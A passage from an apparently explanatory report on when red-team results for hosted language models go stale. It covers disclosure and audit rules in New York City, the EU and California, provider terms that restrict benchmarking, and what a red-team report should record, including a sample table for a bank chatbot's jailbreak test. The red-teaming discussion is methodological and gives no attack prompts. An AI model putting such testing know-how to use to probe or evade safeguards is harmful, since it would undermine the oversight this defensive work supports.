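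Abraham and Bucknall also expect providers to resist because of the compliance costs, the additional audits and the loss of flexibility. They reply that aviation, pharmaceuticals and medical devices already have formal rules for disclosing changes, though they don't claim the risks are the same. Chauvin, in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, favours a simpler rule under which providers may make small changes but should always disclose them, so users can check their own applications. This avoids arguments over the threshold for disclosure, but customers would have to work out which of the many notices matter to them.

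### What the law requires

New York City Council's *Local Law 144* (2021) sets a fixed interval for re-testing software that substantially helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the previous year. The city's rules, reproduced in AGORA's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* (2023), apply the same limit to continued use. In one of their examples, an employment agency relying on a ten-month-old audit needs a new one once 12 months have passed. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

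Neither the law nor the rules require an earlier audit if the model behind the tool changes. Most of the models in Facchini's study became unavailable to him within a year, so an employer in the same position could have held a valid audit of a model it could no longer call. (Facchini's own subject, investment decisions, falls outside the law.)

An audit can be out of date on the day it is finished. The rules normally require auditors to use data from the tool's past use, and one example involves an employer with three years of data. If the provider replaced the model twice in that time, the audit would average the results of three models. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), guidance from the city department that enforces the law, confirms that the law doesn't specify what period the data must cover or require employers to act on the results, although laws against discrimination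 may require them to act.

The State Comptroller called enforcement of Local Law 144 "ineffective" in December 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports that the department has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. In October 2026 the City Council held a hearing on ten further AI proposals. In testimony for the US Chamber of Commerce, *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, Tomkowitz (2026) objected that several would require companies to meet standards that nobody has yet defined.

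The European Union relies more on events to trigger re-testing. Article 72 of its AI Act requires companies that offer high-risk systems to monitor them throughout their lifetime. But Facchini reads the Act as setting no notice period for changes to a model that such a company rents. Abraham and Bucknall add that European rules use terms such as "material" and "substantial" change without clear behavioural thresholds. The European Commission has published an indicative threshold for substantial modification, based on computing power, but it applies mainly to fine-tuning, whereas rewriting a system prompt requires no training, however much it changes the answers.

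The general-purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way for providers to meet their obligations under the Act, is more specific. According to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the obligations took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission was to begin enforcing them a year later. The Code's safety chapter, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, applies only to the most advanced models. Its drafters assumed it would cover about 5 to 15 companies.

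Signatories to the chapter agree to run lighter evaluations at trigger points they choose, based for example on time, training compute or user access. They also send the EU's AI Office a report explaining why a model's risks are acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that explanation. They must update the report if something materially undermines the explanation. The chapter's examples include further post-training, new tools, serious incidents and better evaluation methods. An advance in attack techniques can therefore require an update even if the model stays the same.

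A provider that deliberately changes the model must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. For its most capable models, the provider must also update the report at least every six months, unless the model's capabilities and behaviour haven't changed, a more capable model will arrive within a month, or the model counts as similarly safe to one already assessed. Each update includes a changelog with a version number and date. Of these rules, this comes closest to what a re-tester needs, but "materially" leaves room for judgement, and the full report goes to the AI Office rather than to customers such as the bank.

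California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), became law in September 2025. It requires developers of frontier models, which are models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, to publish a transparency report when they release a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk in the report. National Law Review lists the duty to publish these reports as already in effect.

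The law does not define "substantially modified". It requires large frontier developers to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide what counts, so two companies could treat the same change differently and both comply. Smaller frontier developers don't have to explain how they decide. From January 2027, a state department will review the law's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" each year, but not the meaning of "substantially modified".

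SB 53 would seldom help the bank anyway. The catastrophic risks it covers involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage, from causes such as weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. A model becoming more likely to write a fraudulent message that claims to be from a bank would probably not qualify.

### When providers restrict testing

A provider's contract may forbid outsiders from re-testing its model. Abraham and Bucknall judge that six of the nine providers they examined restrict benchmarking. Cohere's terms prohibit using its service "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses against building competing products, which a provider could interpret broadly enough to cover benchmarking. Together AI, which hosts models, also prohibits benchmarking.

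In July 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under its competing-product clause, and according to press reports, benchmarking was among Anthropic's concerns. The case shows that a provider may enforce such a clause, but it is weaker evidence of what would happen to a university or a bank, because OpenAI is a direct competitor. Uncertainty about enforcement may still discourage testers, particularly since a red-team test consists of requests that a provider would normally regard as misuse.

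Abraham and Bucknall propose a safe harbour, a legal protection for people who test in good faith for research, auditing or governance. Testers might have to disclose their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the provider within a set period. The commercial condition would need careful wording, because a strict version could exclude paid auditors and companies that test their own chatbots. If testers had to give notice in advance, a dishonest provider could treat their requests differently.

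The Code of Practice already protects independent evaluators to a limited extent. Its signatories agree to give an adequate number of them free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards. They also agree not to retaliate against evaluators for testing or publishing. Among other conditions, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data or endanger public safety. But the provider sets the selection criteria, so the bank's testers would not automatically qualify. The provider can also drop the access for a model that counts as similarly safe to an earlier one.

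The provider can delay publication by up to 30 business days, or longer in exceptional cases. This gives it time to fix a weakness before attackers learn of it, but the findings may describe an old system by the time they appear.

### What a report should state

Readers can judge whether a result still applies only if the report describes what the testers tested and how to check it again. *ICML Should Treat Hosted LLM APIs as Versioned Dependencies*, a position paper from the 2026 conference, proposes that researchers attach a drift-audit record to any paper whose main claims depend on a hosted model. The record has three parts:

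- a small set of probes for properties that should stay constant, such as a valid output format, the right tool call or a refusal;
- details of the model and settings in a form that software can read;
- a script that repeats the probes and reports any differences.

The obvious objection is that this adds work for authors. The paper responds that the probes are few and the work they require is bounded, and acknowledges that version records and changelogs from providers would reduce it. It predicts that the records would make results easier to replicate and failures quicker to diagnose, but leaves this for others to test. The objection seems weak for a red-team report, because the testers already have the prompts, settings and answers, and saving them takes little work compared with finding the attacks.

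Facchini recommends saving the model name requested, the name returned, the fingerprint, and a hash of the prompts and the scoring rules. Without such a record, later disputes can be impossible to settle, as he found with GPT-4.1's answers from 2025. *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem* reports that editing the judge's instructions can change a study's conclusions, so the report should also include those instructions.

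The table shows what the bank's March report could contain, with invented dates.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Result | 6 of 200 prompts succeeded, with one attempt each (3%; 95% interval 1.4% to 6.4%) |
| Date and access | 10 March 2026, through the public chatbot, with the response cache off |
| Model | Name requested, name returned and fingerprint for every response |
| The bank's components | Hashes of the system prompt, retrieval index and output filter |
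| The provider's components | Filter and serving software: versions not disclosed |
| Scoring | Judge model, version and instructions; the rule for counting a success |
| Drift-audit record | Ten probes, their March answers and the script |
| The result expires if | The provider replaces or redirects the model, or the bank changes its prompt, filter or index |
| The result is suspended if | The daily probe raises an alarm, until the bank has run the medium suite |
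| New attacks | The 3% covers the March prompts only; a new technique calls for a new test |
| Latest date of use | 10 June 2026 |

Large changes occur at an average rate of 0.86 a year, so if a test result expires after three months, there is about a one-in-five chance that a large change occurs before then. A bank whose chatbot can move customers' money might choose a limit of one month, while a company that uses a model to suggest slogans could accept a year.

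The entry for the provider's components matters even without a version number, because if the bank left it out, a reader might assume that the testers had checked the filter and found it unchanged. The script may also stop working when the provider retires the model. A reader who gets an error message at least knows that the result no longer describes a system available under that name.
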